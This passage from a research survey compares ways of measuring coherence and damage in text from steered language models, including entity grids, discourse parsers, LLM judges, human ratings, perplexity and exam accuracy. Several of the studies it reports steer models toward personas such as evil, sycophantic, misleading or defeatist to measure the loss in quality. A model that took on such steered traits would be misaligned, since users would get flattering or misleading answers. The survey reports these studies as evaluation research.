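|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cont.Arg1 | Cont.Arg1 | Cont.Arg1 | – | – | – |
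| 2 | – | – | Cont.Arg2, Temp.Arg1 | Cont.Arg2, Temp.Arg1 | Cont.Arg2, Temp.Arg1 | – |
| 3 | – | – | – | – | Temp.Arg2 | Temp.Arg2 |

A cell with two roles starts or ends more than one transition, so there are 18 transitions of length two. The step from Cont.Arg1 to Cont.Arg2 occurs once, in the "firm" column, so its share is 1/18, or 0.056. As with the entity grid, a ranker learns weights for these shares from pairs of original and shuffled texts.

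On the shuffling test, the matrix picked the original *Wall Street Journal* article in 88.1 percent of pairs, and an entity grid did so in 85.7 percent. The matrix also did better on the earthquake reports but not on the accident reports. Combining both sets of features gave the best results on all three collections, from 89.3 to 91.6 percent. Two people shown 50 pairs from each collection both chose the original in 90 to 94 percent, which left little room for improvement.

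In one control experiment, Lin and colleagues deleted the relation types from the matrix and kept only Arg1 and Arg2. Accuracy on the newspaper articles was 88.3 percent, no worse than before, and it fell by 0.6 points on the earthquake texts and 2.3 on the accident texts. Much of the matrix's success therefore came from recording which words stood on which side of a link, rather than whether the link was a cause or a contrast, so the matrix looks less promising as a test of logic.

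Feng and colleagues replaced the PDTB relations with RST ones, and Arg1 and Arg2 with nucleus and satellite. A word gets a role in a high-level relation if it occurs in one of the relation's main units. They find these units by following the nucleus at each branch down to a leaf. In answer A, "ruling" in the last sentence gets a role in the Background relation between that sentence and the first, a link that the PDTB matrix lacks. They tested the features on shuffled newspaper articles and on pairs of essays by learners of English, where the task was to identify the essay with the higher human score for organization.

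| Features | Shuffled articles | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Entity grid | 95.1% | 66.4% |
| PDTB roles | 97.2% | 82.2% |
| RST roles, links within or between neighbouring sentences | 98.5% | 87.2% |
| RST roles, whole tree | 99.1% | 88.3% |

Discourse relations helped far more on the essays than on the shuffled articles. The whole RST tree added only 1.1 points on the essays beyond the local RST links, so most of RST's advantage over PDTB doesn't depend on long-distance structure. Feng and colleagues attribute that advantage to coverage, because an RST parser labels the entire text. Organization isn't quite the same as coherence, which they suggest is partly why the entity grid did so badly on the essays.

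### Do relations belong to words or to sentences?

Mesgar and Strube (2015), in *Graph-based Coherence Modeling For Assessing Readability*, object to the design of both matrices. A relation connects sentences or clauses, so it makes little sense to treat it as a property of each word inside them. In answer A, for example, the whole appeal follows from the fine, and the word "firm" has no causal role of its own.

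One variant of the entity graph keeps its score but draws the arrows between sentences that a discourse relation connects. On *Wall Street Journal* articles that three people had rated for readability, the score's correlation with the ratings was 0.15. Adding the entity links raised it to 0.19. Neither correlation was statistically significant, but the p-values imply a sample of only about 27 articles, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The discourse relations came from the treebank's hand-made labels, so parser error can't explain the weak result.

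The graph links related sentences but omits the type of relation. A text of N sentences scores (N − 1)/N if each neighbouring pair has one relation and there are no others. Answers A, B and D would all score 0.67, provided the parser finds some relation between the loop's identical sentences.

In *Discourse Relation-Enhanced Neural Coherence Modeling*, Liu and Strube (2025) returned to sequences of relations between sentences, with a much better parser and finer labels. They trained a small neural network to predict whether a text had low, medium or high coherence from only the sequence of labels. On the Enron emails from GCDC, a corpus of everyday writing with expert coherence ratings, it classified 44.2 percent of texts correctly, compared with 46.2 percent for the same kind of network given the words. Shuffling the labels reduced accuracy to 37.4 percent, so their order carried information.

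Some individual patterns also correlated with the ratings. For example, the sequence Cause, NoRel, Conjunction had a correlation of −0.48 with coherence in the Enron emails. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the published patterns are the strongest of thousands of possible ones, and some of their p-values imply samples of only a few dozen texts.

### Combining entities, relations and text

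In a second paper from the same year, *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment*, Liu and Strube tested whether discourse relations improve coherence assessment when added to entities and to modern language models. Their parser labels links between neighbouring sentences with 15 explicit types, or with 14 implicit types plus NoRel. On PDTB test data, it correctly labelled 89.6 percent of explicit relations and 67.8 percent of implicit ones. They also linked any two sentences that shared a noun or referred to the same thing.

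Two methods give this information to a model. The fusion method puts sentences, entities and relations into one sequence and gives each item a start and an end position. The first sentence has the position (1, 1), and a relation between the first two sentences has (1, 2). Each relation can exchange information only with the sentences it connects. The prompt method writes the links out as a list, such as "(s₁, cause, s₂)", and asks a language model to consider them when it rates the text.

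*CoheSentia* (2023), one of the three datasets, contains 500 short stories written by versions of GPT-3. Maimon and Tsarfaty corrected the grammar by hand and had trained crowdworkers rate the stories' coherence. They either scored the whole story at once or judged each sentence in turn, giving reasons for any fault, before scoring the story. Weighted kappa between raters was 0.69 for the first method and 0.83 for the second, so judging each sentence in turn seems to help raters agree.

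The other two datasets were GCDC and a set of TOEFL essays by learners of English, graded low, medium or high. Essay grades also reflect things other than coherence. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the three labels. Its last two columns compare text alone with text plus both kinds of link. "Untrained" means the model was not trained on the rating task.

| Model | GCDC, text only | GCDC, with entities | GCDC, with relations | GCDC, with both | CoheSentia | TOEFL |
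|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fusion | 60.10 | 61.83 | 62.48 | 63.24 | 60.64 → 66.24 | 75.08 → 78.66 |
| Llama 8B, fusion | 59.27 | 60.73 | 61.51 | 63.18 | 63.13 → 69.12 | 74.24 → 77.81 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned prompt | 58.96 | 59.84 | 60.50 | 61.33 | 64.95 → 67.28 | 77.13 → 78.39 |
| Llama 8B, untrained prompt | 40.88 | 45.00 | 46.50 | 46.88 | 50.10 → 53.83 | 51.41 → 57.49 |
| Llama 70B, untrained prompt | 49.63 | 51.63 | 53.50 | 54.75 | 55.07 → 57.56 | 55.93 → 60.75 |

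Relations helped slightly more than entities on GCDC, and using both was best in every row. The gains were small. For RoBERTa, a text-reading model from 2019, the improvement from 60.10 to 63.24 is about 25 of the 800 test texts.

The tests that prompt a model without training it most resemble an ordinary coherence judge. The links raised the smaller Llama's average accuracy by 5.1 points, to 46.88, because its text-only accuracies on the four sources average 41.75 and not the reported 40.88. With the text alone, the larger Llama did better on GCDC and CoheSentia than the smaller one did with all the links, but slightly worse on TOEFL, so neither a stronger judge nor a parser always helps more. Over half the CoheSentia stories have the top rating, so the smaller Llama's 53.83 percent there is at most a few points better than always answering "high".

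Accuracy on bad texts matters most for measuring damage. On one TOEFL topic where over 90 percent of essays had medium or high grades, the Llama fusion model identified 66.7 percent of the low-graded essays from the text alone and 81.2 percent with both kinds of link.

The links also helped when Liu and Strube trained on one kind of text and tested on another. A Llama fusion model trained on the Enron emails was right for 47.5 percent of texts from the other three GCDC sources using the text alone, and for 53.8 percent with the links. Adding the links raised the fine-tuned prompt's accuracy from 52.5 to 56.0 percent. Even with the links, the fusion model's accuracy was about ten points lower than the 64.2 percent averaged by fusion models trained on those three sources. Applying such a model to steered or unlearned text is a bigger change from its training data than going from emails to restaurant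 reviews.

### What 63 percent accuracy permits

Accuracy of 63 percent on three labels can conceal an almost complete failure on one of them. Liu and Strube also report macro-F1, which scores each label by combining how many of its texts the model finds with how often the model is right when it uses the label, then averages the three scores equally. The RoBERTa model with 63.24 percent accuracy had a macro-F1 of only 50.56. These invented results for 100 texts would give nearly the same two figures:

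| True coherence | Predicted high | Predicted medium | Predicted low |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (50 texts) | 43 | 2 | 5 |
| Medium (20 texts) | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Low (30 texts) | 10 | 2 | 18 |

This model classifies 63 texts correctly and has a macro-F1 of 50, but it identifies only 2 of the 20 medium-coherence texts and labels a third of the incoherent ones as highly coherent. It is therefore too unreliable for judging whether a particular answer is incoherent.

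The model could still detect a change in an average. Suppose steering turns 10 answers in every 100 from high to low coherence. The share predicted high would fall by 10 × (0.86 − 0.33), or about 5.3 points. This understates the damage by nearly half, but the drop would be visible with enough prompts. The calculation assumes that the model's error rates are the same on damaged text as on its test text, which the cross-domain results make doubtful.

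### Parser errors

Discourse parsers have improved a great deal since 2011, when the one Lin and colleagues used had an F1 of about 25 on implicit relations, even when it only had to distinguish the broad classes. But at 67.8 percent accuracy, errors still accumulate quickly. If they are independent, the parser labels both links in answer A correctly 46 percent of the time (0.678²), and all eight implicit links in a nine-sentence text about 4 percent of the time.

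Results from the 2025 DISRPT competition are similar. The system by Ju and colleagues, a fine-tuned model with four billion parameters, averaged 71.3 percent across 38 collections of text in 16 languages, with 17 labels. It didn't have to find the two spans to compare, because the organizers supplied them. *CLaC at DISRPT 2025* (2025) reports that prompting a general language model for the label did poorly compared with trained models. Figures from other research can be hard to compare. For instance, *Improving Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Natural Language Explanations from LLMs* (2026) tests only the four broad classes, which is easier than choosing among 15 labels.

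A coherence model can benefit from an imperfect parser because it learns from the labels the parser produces, including the wrong ones. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have learned mainly from the relations their parser detected with confidence. But in a before-and-after comparison, if an intervention makes a model write shorter sentences or drop connectives, the parser will make different mistakes, and the score may change even if the text is equally coherent. Damaged text also contains many unrelated neighbouring sentences, but NoRel, the label for such pairs, makes up only 8 percent of the implicit examples on which Liu and Strube trained their parser.

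### A false "So"

Answer D is harder for a relation-based measure than it first appears. "So" is an explicit connective, the kind parsers handle best, and the correct label for it is a causal one. The label records the link that the writer signalled, whether or not the content supports it. With the prompt method, the links in answers A and D would look roughly like this:

| Answer | Relations | Shared entities |
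|---|---|---|
| A (coherent) | 1–2 cause, 2–3 temporal | 1–2, 2–3 |
| D (contradiction) | 1–2 cause, 2–3 cause | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 |

If anything, D looks better connected. A model that received only these links could not detect the contradiction, and a more accurate parser wouldn't help. Without the "So", a parser might label the last link as a contrast, but contrasts are common in good writing too. The fusion and prompt methods also include the sentences themselves, so a model using them could still detect the fault from the text, even though the relation labels would suggest that D is coherent. Liu and Strube did not test false connectives separately.

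Maimon and Tsarfaty give a very similar example, in which Dan is a tough guy and "So, it was easy for him to cry". They class it as a cohesion fault, meaning a broken link or an unclear reference. Contradictions count as consistency faults, and D arguably has both kinds of fault. Across their stories, the number of cohesion faults correlated at −0.81 with the final coherence score, compared with −0.63 for consistency faults. Cohesion faults were also more common, which may account for some of the difference.

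Their sentence-by-sentence questions test D more directly than relation labels do. With no training on the task, GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 72 percent for detecting incoherent sentences and 62 percent for consistency, but only 24 percent for scoring whole stories from 1 to 5. Current models are far stronger, so those figures are probably out of date. The method is still worth copying, because asking whether sentence 3 is compatible with sentences 1 and 2 makes the judge check for the contradiction.

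### Chains of reasoning

Relation labels also don't show whether a calculation is correct. In "The fine was 200 euros a day for 12 days, so the firm owed 2,600 euros", the second clause is correctly labelled as an inference from the first, but the total should be 2,400. Long reasoning by a model is also hard to assess because it is full of false starts that the model later abandons, so a statement followed by its opposite may be a successful correction.

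Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, argue that RST and similar schemes don't suit chains of reasoning, partly because they have no labels for checking earlier steps. Their scheme has 14 kinds of link, including "infer", "verify", "backtrack" and "attack" (a step that contradicts or corrects an earlier one). Every link runs from an earlier step to a later one, and a step can have several links. They use a language-model judge to assess separately whether steps are correct. Pairs of co-authors labelled 31 chains of reasoning with very high agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92 for links, where 1 is perfect).

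Language models then labelled 1,260 more chains from five models, on competition mathematics, science questions and debating topics. In the reasoning models, 14.4 percent of the incorrect steps fed into a wrong final answer, 6.0 percent fed into a correct one, and 79.6 percent had no connection to the answer. When a model explicitly corrected a step midway, the share of correct steps rose from 64 to 84 percent. Counting errors or contradictions would therefore exaggerate how badly a model reasons. An intervention that made the model check its work less often could also lower the count of contradictions while making its answers worse.

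The percentages depend on the automatic labels, which had an F1 of only 0.65 for links when Lee and colleagues compared them with the hand-labelled chains. A single missed link can make an error seem unconnected to the final answer, so the true share of harmless errors may be lower than 79.6 percent.

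## Steered text: how perplexity, judges and people agree

Most of the evidence on entity grids and discourse parsers comes from ordinary writing. The evidence on perplexity and judges' scores is more direct, because several studies from 2026 applied two or more measures to the same steered text, and some also had people rate it.

### Judges and human raters

Macocco and colleagues tried to make models bring a chosen concept, such as carrots, into their answers to vague prompts like "Describe a place". They used three sizes of Qwen3 and one of SmolLM3, each in a base version, which continues text, and an instruction-tuned version, which is trained to follow requests. They compared three steering methods with prompting, fine-tuning and no intervention. For each of 60 concepts, every combination of model and method produced 1,000 texts of up to 100 tokens. A judge model with 32 billion parameters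 scored the texts from 0 to 2 for fluency, presence of the concept and relevance to the prompt.

The researchers then rated about 1,200 of the texts themselves, following the judge's instructions and without knowing where each text came from. Weighted kappa between their ratings and the judge's was 0.62 for fluency, 0.78 for presence of the concept and 0.46 for relevance to the prompt. On 30 texts that they all rated, their kappa with one another averaged 0.82 across the measures, higher than their agreement with the judge. This comparison may not hold for outside readers, because people who wrote a study together probably apply its rubric more alike than strangers would.

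Agreement on relevance is low because the judge often gave 2 where the human rater gave 1. The scores matched on 817 texts, differed by one point on 326 and differed by two on 45. In 176 of the one-point disagreements, the human rater gave 1 and the judge gave 2. Typically the prompt was something like "Explain a belief" and the model defined the word "belief" instead of explaining one. If all 176 counted as matches, exact agreement would rise from 69 to 84 percent. But the judge was instructed to give 1 to a text that only elaborates on the instruction, so it did not follow its prompt in these cases.

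Under the original AxBench prompt, the judge gives an explanation and then a score. Macocco and colleagues found that the judge agreed better with people when it gave the score first, which also cut the reply from about 150 tokens to 10.

Human and judge ratings agreed much less in another comparison on steered text, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026). Spearman's correlation between them was 0.55 for presence of the concept but only 0.19 for fluency. The paper attributes the low fluency correlation to a ceiling effect. People gave 77 percent of the texts the top fluency score of 2, which left little variation to correlate with the judge's scores. The judge was stricter and gave 175 of 296 texts a 1.

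A ceiling lowers correlations, but it can't fully explain the low correlation here. If both figures cover the same texts, at least 36 percent of them got a 2 from people and a 1 from the judge. People and the judge therefore gave the same score to at most 64 percent of the texts, compared with 85 percent exact agreement on fluency in Macocco and colleagues' data.

The results most likely differ because the texts were damaged to different degrees. Macocco and colleagues' sample included text from base models stuck in obvious loops, which a judge and a person will both score 0. When nearly all the texts are passable, agreement depends on how small faults are scored, and the judge seems to apply a different standard to those than ordinary readers do. The two studies also used different raters, which could explain some of the difference.

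Judges agree closely with people when they sort texts into a few broad classes. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), a judge labelled texts as under-steered, successfully steered or over-steered, and its agreement with human annotators on 600 texts had a kappa of 0.83. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), a judge labelled texts as "normal", "related to the target concept" or "corrupted", and matched one annotator 94 percent of the time. Both sets of labels also cover whether the steering worked, which is easier to judge than damage, so these figures probably overstate how well a judge recognizes damage alone.

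The only human check of AxBench's judge is small. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same prompts and judge model, five people each rated 30 steered texts. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the human ratings, and the human ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with each other. On that evidence, the judge is about as good as one more human rater, but the human raters agreed only moderately. The paper gives no separate figure for fluency.

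Izawa and colleagues compared a language model's coherence scores with people's judgements. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (defeatist). GPT-4.1 mini scored the coherence of the answers from 0 to 100. Three people, none of them native English speakers, then chose the more coherent answer in each of 60 pairs. Each person agreed with GPT-4.1 mini on 54 to 56 pairs, or 91.7 percent on average.

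These pairs were easy to tell apart because one answer had a coherence score above 80 and the other a score between 10 and 30, a gap of at least 50 points. The result shows that the judge can distinguish good text from very poor text, but not that an answer scoring 75 reads better than one scoring 60. It also doesn't support any particular cutoff, including the 80 that Izawa and colleagues later use in a trade-off score.

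Agreement also varied by persona. Izawa and colleagues found that low-scoring answers often had whole words in capitals and few line breaks, especially for the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas. The raters agreed with the judge every time on those three personas, and 83 percent of the time on the other three, where these features were less common. With only 30 pairs in each group, the difference could be chance, but the raters and the judge may have been reacting partly to formatting.

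Two more studies compare average ratings from people with automatic ones. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people on texts steered towards basic emotions. Comprehensibility typically began to fall at a steering strength of about 0.15, and automatic quality ratings followed much the same curve as the human ones. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), ten annotators rated answers to 50 prompts under three methods, and their average ratings followed the same trends as the judge's. Agreement on individual texts could still be poor in both studies, even though the averages are similar.

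### Perplexity and type-token ratio against judged fluency

Macocco and colleagues' main result is how closely measures that need less compute than the judge agree with its fluency scores. They averaged each measure over all the texts from each of 48 combinations (eight models under six conditions, including no intervention), then calculated Spearman's correlation between those averages and the judge's average fluency scores. The correlation was 0 for generative perplexity, scored by a separate 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.81 for the type-token ratio, the highest of these measures.

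Five of the paper's sample texts show how perplexity can mislead. The perplexities in the table come from the paper. The type-token ratios were counted by hand for this report, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times over | 4.29 | 0.17 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.58 |
| A sentence about London's population | 14.41 | 1.00 |
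| A fairy-tale opening about a rabbit | 17.47 | 0.90 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.86 |

The loop has the best perplexity because repetition is easy to predict. A short, grammatical question that pairs "sound" with "carrot" has the worst. Fine-tuned models produced many sentences like this, with unusual word choices and little context to help the scoring model predict them. Perplexity is low for loops and high for garbled text, though both are bad, and it can also be high for good, original writing. Over the whole set, these effects happened to cancel out, leaving little correlation between perplexity and quality.

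The type-token ratio puts the loop last, as it should. Even so, there are several reasons to expect less than 0.81 from it elsewhere.

First, the fluency prompt gives "incomprehensible or repetitive" text as an example of what should score 0, so a measure of repetition is bound to correlate with the score, at least when loops are the main kind of damage. Macocco and colleagues say the ratio may not be sensitive enough to detect the subtler effects of gentler methods. It would also miss scrambled word order.

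Much of the correlation may also come from the ratio separating damaged base models from undamaged instruction-tuned ones. Steering barely affected the instruction-tuned models, whose average fluency stayed close to 2, so about half of the 48 points lie near the top of the scale. These models, especially after fine-tuning, also tended to write shorter texts, which raises the ratio regardless of quality.

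All the correlations are over averages, so they don't show that a low ratio identifies a bad text. This also makes it odd that Macocco and colleagues suggest perplexity may be suitable for comparing models but is unreliable for assessing single texts. Their own correlation is over averages for models and methods, and it is 0. With only 48 points, a true correlation of up to about 0.3 in either direction could easily give that result, but the result still provides no reason to trust perplexity for comparing models.

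They also checked whether models gave nearly the same answer every time, which the type-token ratio can't detect because it measures one text at a time. They averaged the similarity between the sentence embeddings of pairs of texts, and this average rose sharply when steering successfully introduced the concept. Some of that increase is unavoidable, since texts about carrots will resemble one another. Telling whether a model is repetitive or just staying on topic therefore requires a comparison, such as the same model prompted to discuss carrots.

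### Coherence collapses, other measures lag

Izawa and colleagues tracked the measures as steering strength increased. They print example answers from Qwen, each with a trait score and a coherence score. The system prompt already asked for the persona, so trait scores are well above zero even without steering.

| Strength | Humorous: trait | Humorous: coherence | Defeatist: trait | Defeatist: coherence |
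|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

Steering towards the humorous persona at a strength of 1.0 raised the humour score by three points and lowered coherence by 33. By 2.0, the model's advice on recycling consisted largely of the word "like". Coherence fell much more gradually for the defeatist persona, whose trait score was still rising at 2.5. A strength that is harmless for one vector can therefore severely damage the text when used with another, even in the same model and layer.

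MMLU accuracy stayed within the 0.5 percent mentioned earlier for every persona except the hallucinating one. Scores on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow explicit instructions, declined modestly, and at higher steering strengths than coherence did.

The evidence on perplexity is more mixed than the summary by Izawa and colleagues, who write that perplexity showed no clear correlation with coherence. They report curves but no correlation coefficient. In Qwen, perplexity rose about as much when they steered away from a persona as when they steered towards it, although coherence collapsed much faster when they steered towards it. In Llama, perplexity rose markedly when they steered towards a persona, and the rise broadly matched the fall in coherence.

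In these experiments, perplexity responded to damage but was a poor measure of how much there was. This may be partly because Izawa and colleagues scored the steered text with the unsteered model, so the intended change of style probably also raised perplexity. Their result and the correlation of 0 from Macocco and colleagues therefore have partly different causes. Neither study tested held-out perplexity.

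### Fifteen judged features of discourse

A fall in perplexity or coherence doesn't show what has changed in the writing. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) set out to identify the changes. They steered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B with contrastive activation addition, the averaging method that Panickssery and colleagues used. They used 8,284 questions with two possible answers, in 11 sets on subjects such as seeking wealth, keeping tidy or taking a smaller reward now over a larger one later. Each model answered without steering and at eight steering strengths, four towards the behaviour and four away from it.

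They arrived at their list of features in four steps.

1. A judge compared 288 pairs of steered and unsteered answers and named every way in which they differed. This gave 1,028 labels, many of them duplicates.
2. One person merged similar labels and dropped rare ones, leaving 26 features with short definitions.
3. The judge scored both answers in each pair from 0 (absent) to 2 (strongly present) on all 26 features.
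4. One person scored 120 of the pairs in the same way, and the researchers kept the features on which the person and the judge agreed well enough about the direction of change.

Fifteen features remained, including formality, reasoning depth, repetition, emotional tone, ambiguity, contradiction and whether claims have supporting evidence. These are a judge's opinions, formed without a parser. "Contradiction", for instance, means that a text contains statements that can't all be true, which is the fault in answer D that relation labels don't capture.

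For 23 of the 26 features, the threshold for agreement was a weighted kappa of 0.41. Twelve of the 23 reached it, with an average kappa of 0.48. The average across all 23 was only 0.36, and kappa was 0.04 for two features, prescriptiveness and presupposition. The 0.48 is probably slightly too high, because the same 120 pairs were used both to choose the features and to measure agreement on them.

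Agreement on the scores themselves was often lower than agreement on the direction of change:

| Feature | Kappa, direction of change | Kappa, scores from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims supported by evidence | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Reasoning depth | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Formality | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Repetition | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Self-reference | 0.55 | 0.14 |

The person and the judge often agreed that steering had made a text more repetitive but disagreed on how repetitive it was. An evaluator using these features should therefore compare pairs of answers and give little weight to a single score.

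The other three features, ambiguity, contradiction and metaphor, were rare. Fewer than 15 percent of pairs had a score above 0 for either answer, which makes kappa unreliable. Adarsh and colleagues therefore used PABAK, a version of kappa that treats every category as equally likely by chance, and report an average of 0.90. This is weak evidence that the judge detects contradictions when they occur, because a judge that never reported one could also score high. If the human annotator found contradictions in fewer than 15 percent of pairs, such a judge would agree on at least 85 percent of them and get a PABAK of 0.70 or more.

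This matters because the clearest results concern those three features. Adarsh and colleagues ran 495 significance tests, one for each combination of model, question set and feature, and found a significant shift in 424 of them (86 percent). Ambiguity increased significantly in 94 percent of its tests, contradiction in 91 percent and metaphor in 76 percent. In one example, Qwen generated a rejection of a statement about disregarding rules, followed by an apology and a claim that, as an AI, it has no opinions on rules.

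With hundreds of questions in every set, even tiny shifts can be statistically significant, so they also report how consistently the changes went in one direction. On a scale from 0 (no consistent direction) to 1 (always the same direction), the average was about 0.80 for ambiguity and 0.75 for contradiction. If all the changes were the same size, 0.80 would mean that nine out of ten changed pairs became more ambiguous. The measure leaves out unchanged pairs, so a shift can be very consistent and still affect few answers.

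### When a shift is a loss

More contradiction makes text worse by almost any standard, but for most of the other features, neither an increase nor a decrease is inherently better. When Gemma was asked whether it would misinform tourists, it refused with and without steering, but the steered answer also suggested finding a more ethical way to help them. The judge recorded an increase in "alternative options", which many users would consider an improvement.

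The direction of the shifts also depended on the model and the questions. Steering made the reasoning in Qwen's answers deeper and in Llama's and Gemma's shallower. Formality fell significantly in 46 percent of the tests that measured it and rose significantly in 30 percent. Counting all 424 significant shifts as damage would therefore greatly exaggerate the harm done by steering.

Some shifts may be part of the intended behaviour. When asked whether it would say that AI will bring only benefits, the unsteered Qwen declined and listed several risks, while the steered Qwen agreed. The judge gave the first answer 2 for reasoning depth and the second 0. But an answer that raises no objections has less to explain, and a short answer leaves less room for explanation. Across the features that Adarsh and colleagues tried to repair, Kendall's correlation between the score and the number of words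 reached about 0.6.

Perplexity captured little of this. Its highest correlation with any of the 15 features was 0.38, for "contextualization" (guiding the reader on how to interpret the text) in Qwen. Adarsh and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which tends to give smaller numbers than Pearson's correlation. For normally distributed data, a τ of 0.38 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.56, so the link was moderate for that feature and weaker for most of the others.

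Adarsh and colleagues also tried to undo the shifts by steering a second time. To restore formality, for example, they averaged the hidden states at the end of very formal unsteered answers, subtracted the average for informal ones, and used the difference d as another steering vector:

h ← h + αv ± k|α|d

They raised k until the judge's score returned to its unsteered value. This worked in 78 percent of cases where steering had moved a score from one end of the scale to the other. In about 93 percent of the successful repairs, the model still preferred the same answer option as before the repair. The rate for repetition was only 48 percent. These figures are optimistic, because each answer had seven to nine chances to succeed at different values of k, and the 78 percent uses the best of three variants of the method for each feature and model. A person read 484 of the repaired answers and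 found no obvious defect in 74 percent and repetition in 16 percent.

### Tested and untested comparisons

The table lists the comparisons that researchers have made on steered text. The last four rows are gaps.

| Measures compared | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and people, fluency | Kappa 0.62 (Macocco and colleagues); Spearman 0.19 (*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*) | The researchers were the raters; ceiling in human scores |
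| Judge and people, coherence | Same choice in 91.7% of pairs (Izawa and colleagues) | Only pairs with very different scores |
| Judge and people, 12 common discourse features | Average kappa 0.48 (Adarsh and colleagues) | One rater, 120 pairs |
| Generative perplexity and judged fluency | Spearman 0 (Macocco and colleagues) | 48 averages |
| Type-token ratio and judged fluency | Spearman 0.81 (Macocco and colleagues) | 48 averages; rubric penalizes repetition |
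| Generative perplexity and judged coherence | Fair match on Llama, poor on Qwen (Izawa and colleagues); depends on method and model (Herbster and colleagues) | Curves, no correlations |
| Perplexity and judged discourse features | Kendall's τ at most 0.38 (Adarsh and colleagues) | Three models, one steering method |
| MMLU and judged coherence | MMLU nearly flat as coherence collapses (Izawa and colleagues) | Curves, no correlations |
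| Perplexity or type-token ratio and people | None reported in these studies | |
| Held-out perplexity and judge or people | None reported in these studies | |
| Entity grid or graph and people | No study found | |
| Parsed discourse relations and people | No study found | |

Yang and colleagues ranked steering methods by how much damage they did on each of eleven measures, including judged fluency, MMLU and mathematics problems, and then correlated the rankings. The rankings mostly agreed on the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, except that the rate of refusing harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the other measures. Agreement was mixed on the two-billion version, perhaps because the smaller model fails many of the harder questions even without steering, which leaves its scores little room to fall.

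The two gaps at the bottom of the table also apply to unlearning and refusal training. No published study seems to have run an entity grid or a discourse parser on the output of steered, unlearned or refusal-trained models and compared the scores with human ratings. The closest evidence comes from ordinary machine-written text, such as the GPT-3 stories that Liu and Strube used to test their combined model.

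It is tempting to fill the gaps by chaining results together. If the type-token ratio follows the judge and the judge follows people, then the ratio ought to follow people too. Correlations don't combine so neatly. If two measures have a Pearson correlation of r₁ with the judge and people have a correlation of r₂ with it, the correlation between the measure and people can be anything in the range

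r₁r₂ ± √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

If the ratio's correlation with the judge is 0.81 and the judge's correlation with people is 0.60, the ratio's correlation with people could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.96. If the judge's correlation with people were 0.95, which is plausible for averages over many texts, the lower limit would be 0.59. Using the judge to infer how well the ratio agrees with people is therefore fairly safe for comparing averages but nearly useless for single texts.

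Macocco and colleagues have human fluency ratings for about 1,200 texts. They could directly test how well perplexity and type-token ratio track those ratings by correlating them across the texts, without collecting new data. The same texts would be less useful for testing a grid or a parser, because each 100-token text has only a few sentences and the ratings don't cover coherence.

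## Task accuracy and what coherence says about it

A steered model can get high ratings for fluency and coherence and still give wrong answers, so evaluators also give it tasks with known answers and compare its accuracy with and without steering. The measured loss in accuracy depends heavily on how they obtain the model's answers.

### Three ways to obtain an answer

In the method that takes the least compute, the evaluator poses a multiple-choice question and counts the answer letter with the highest next-token probability as the model's answer, so the model writes nothing. Yang and colleagues score the MMLU exam this way. In a second method, the model reasons in writing before it chooses a letter. A third offers no options, so the model has to write out a solution or a summary.

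Scoring multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters can miss severe damage. Suppose the right answer is A, and a steered model gives a probability of 0.97 to the word "like", 0.012 to A and 0.006 to each of B, C and D. If the model generated its answer, it would almost certainly write "like". But the evaluator compares only the four letters, and A is the most probable of them, so the model is scored as correct.

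Steering is more likely to cause errors in written answers because it acts on every new token and each mistake stays in the text that the model continues from. If each step of a solution has a 2 percent chance of going wrong and no later step corrects the mistake, a ten-step solution fails about 18 percent of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

### Auto Steer on 171 exam questions

The largest losses on MMLU come from an experiment with the second method. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user describes the desired behaviour, and the tool generates examples with and without it. The tool then uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many separate features, to look for features that distinguish the two groups. It returns a short list of features to change and how much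 to change each one.

The experiment used three randomly chosen questions from each MMLU subject, 171 in all, and 14 steering goals. Some goals were harmless styles, such as funny, concise or technical, and others were more relevant to safety, such as persuasive or misleading. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B answered every question for every goal under four conditions, giving 9,576 responses per model. GPT-4o-mini rated the written reasoning from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the requested behaviour.

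| Model | Measure | No steering | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B | Coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 8B | Accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 70B | Behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B | Coherence | 4.94 | 4.94 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| 70B | Accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

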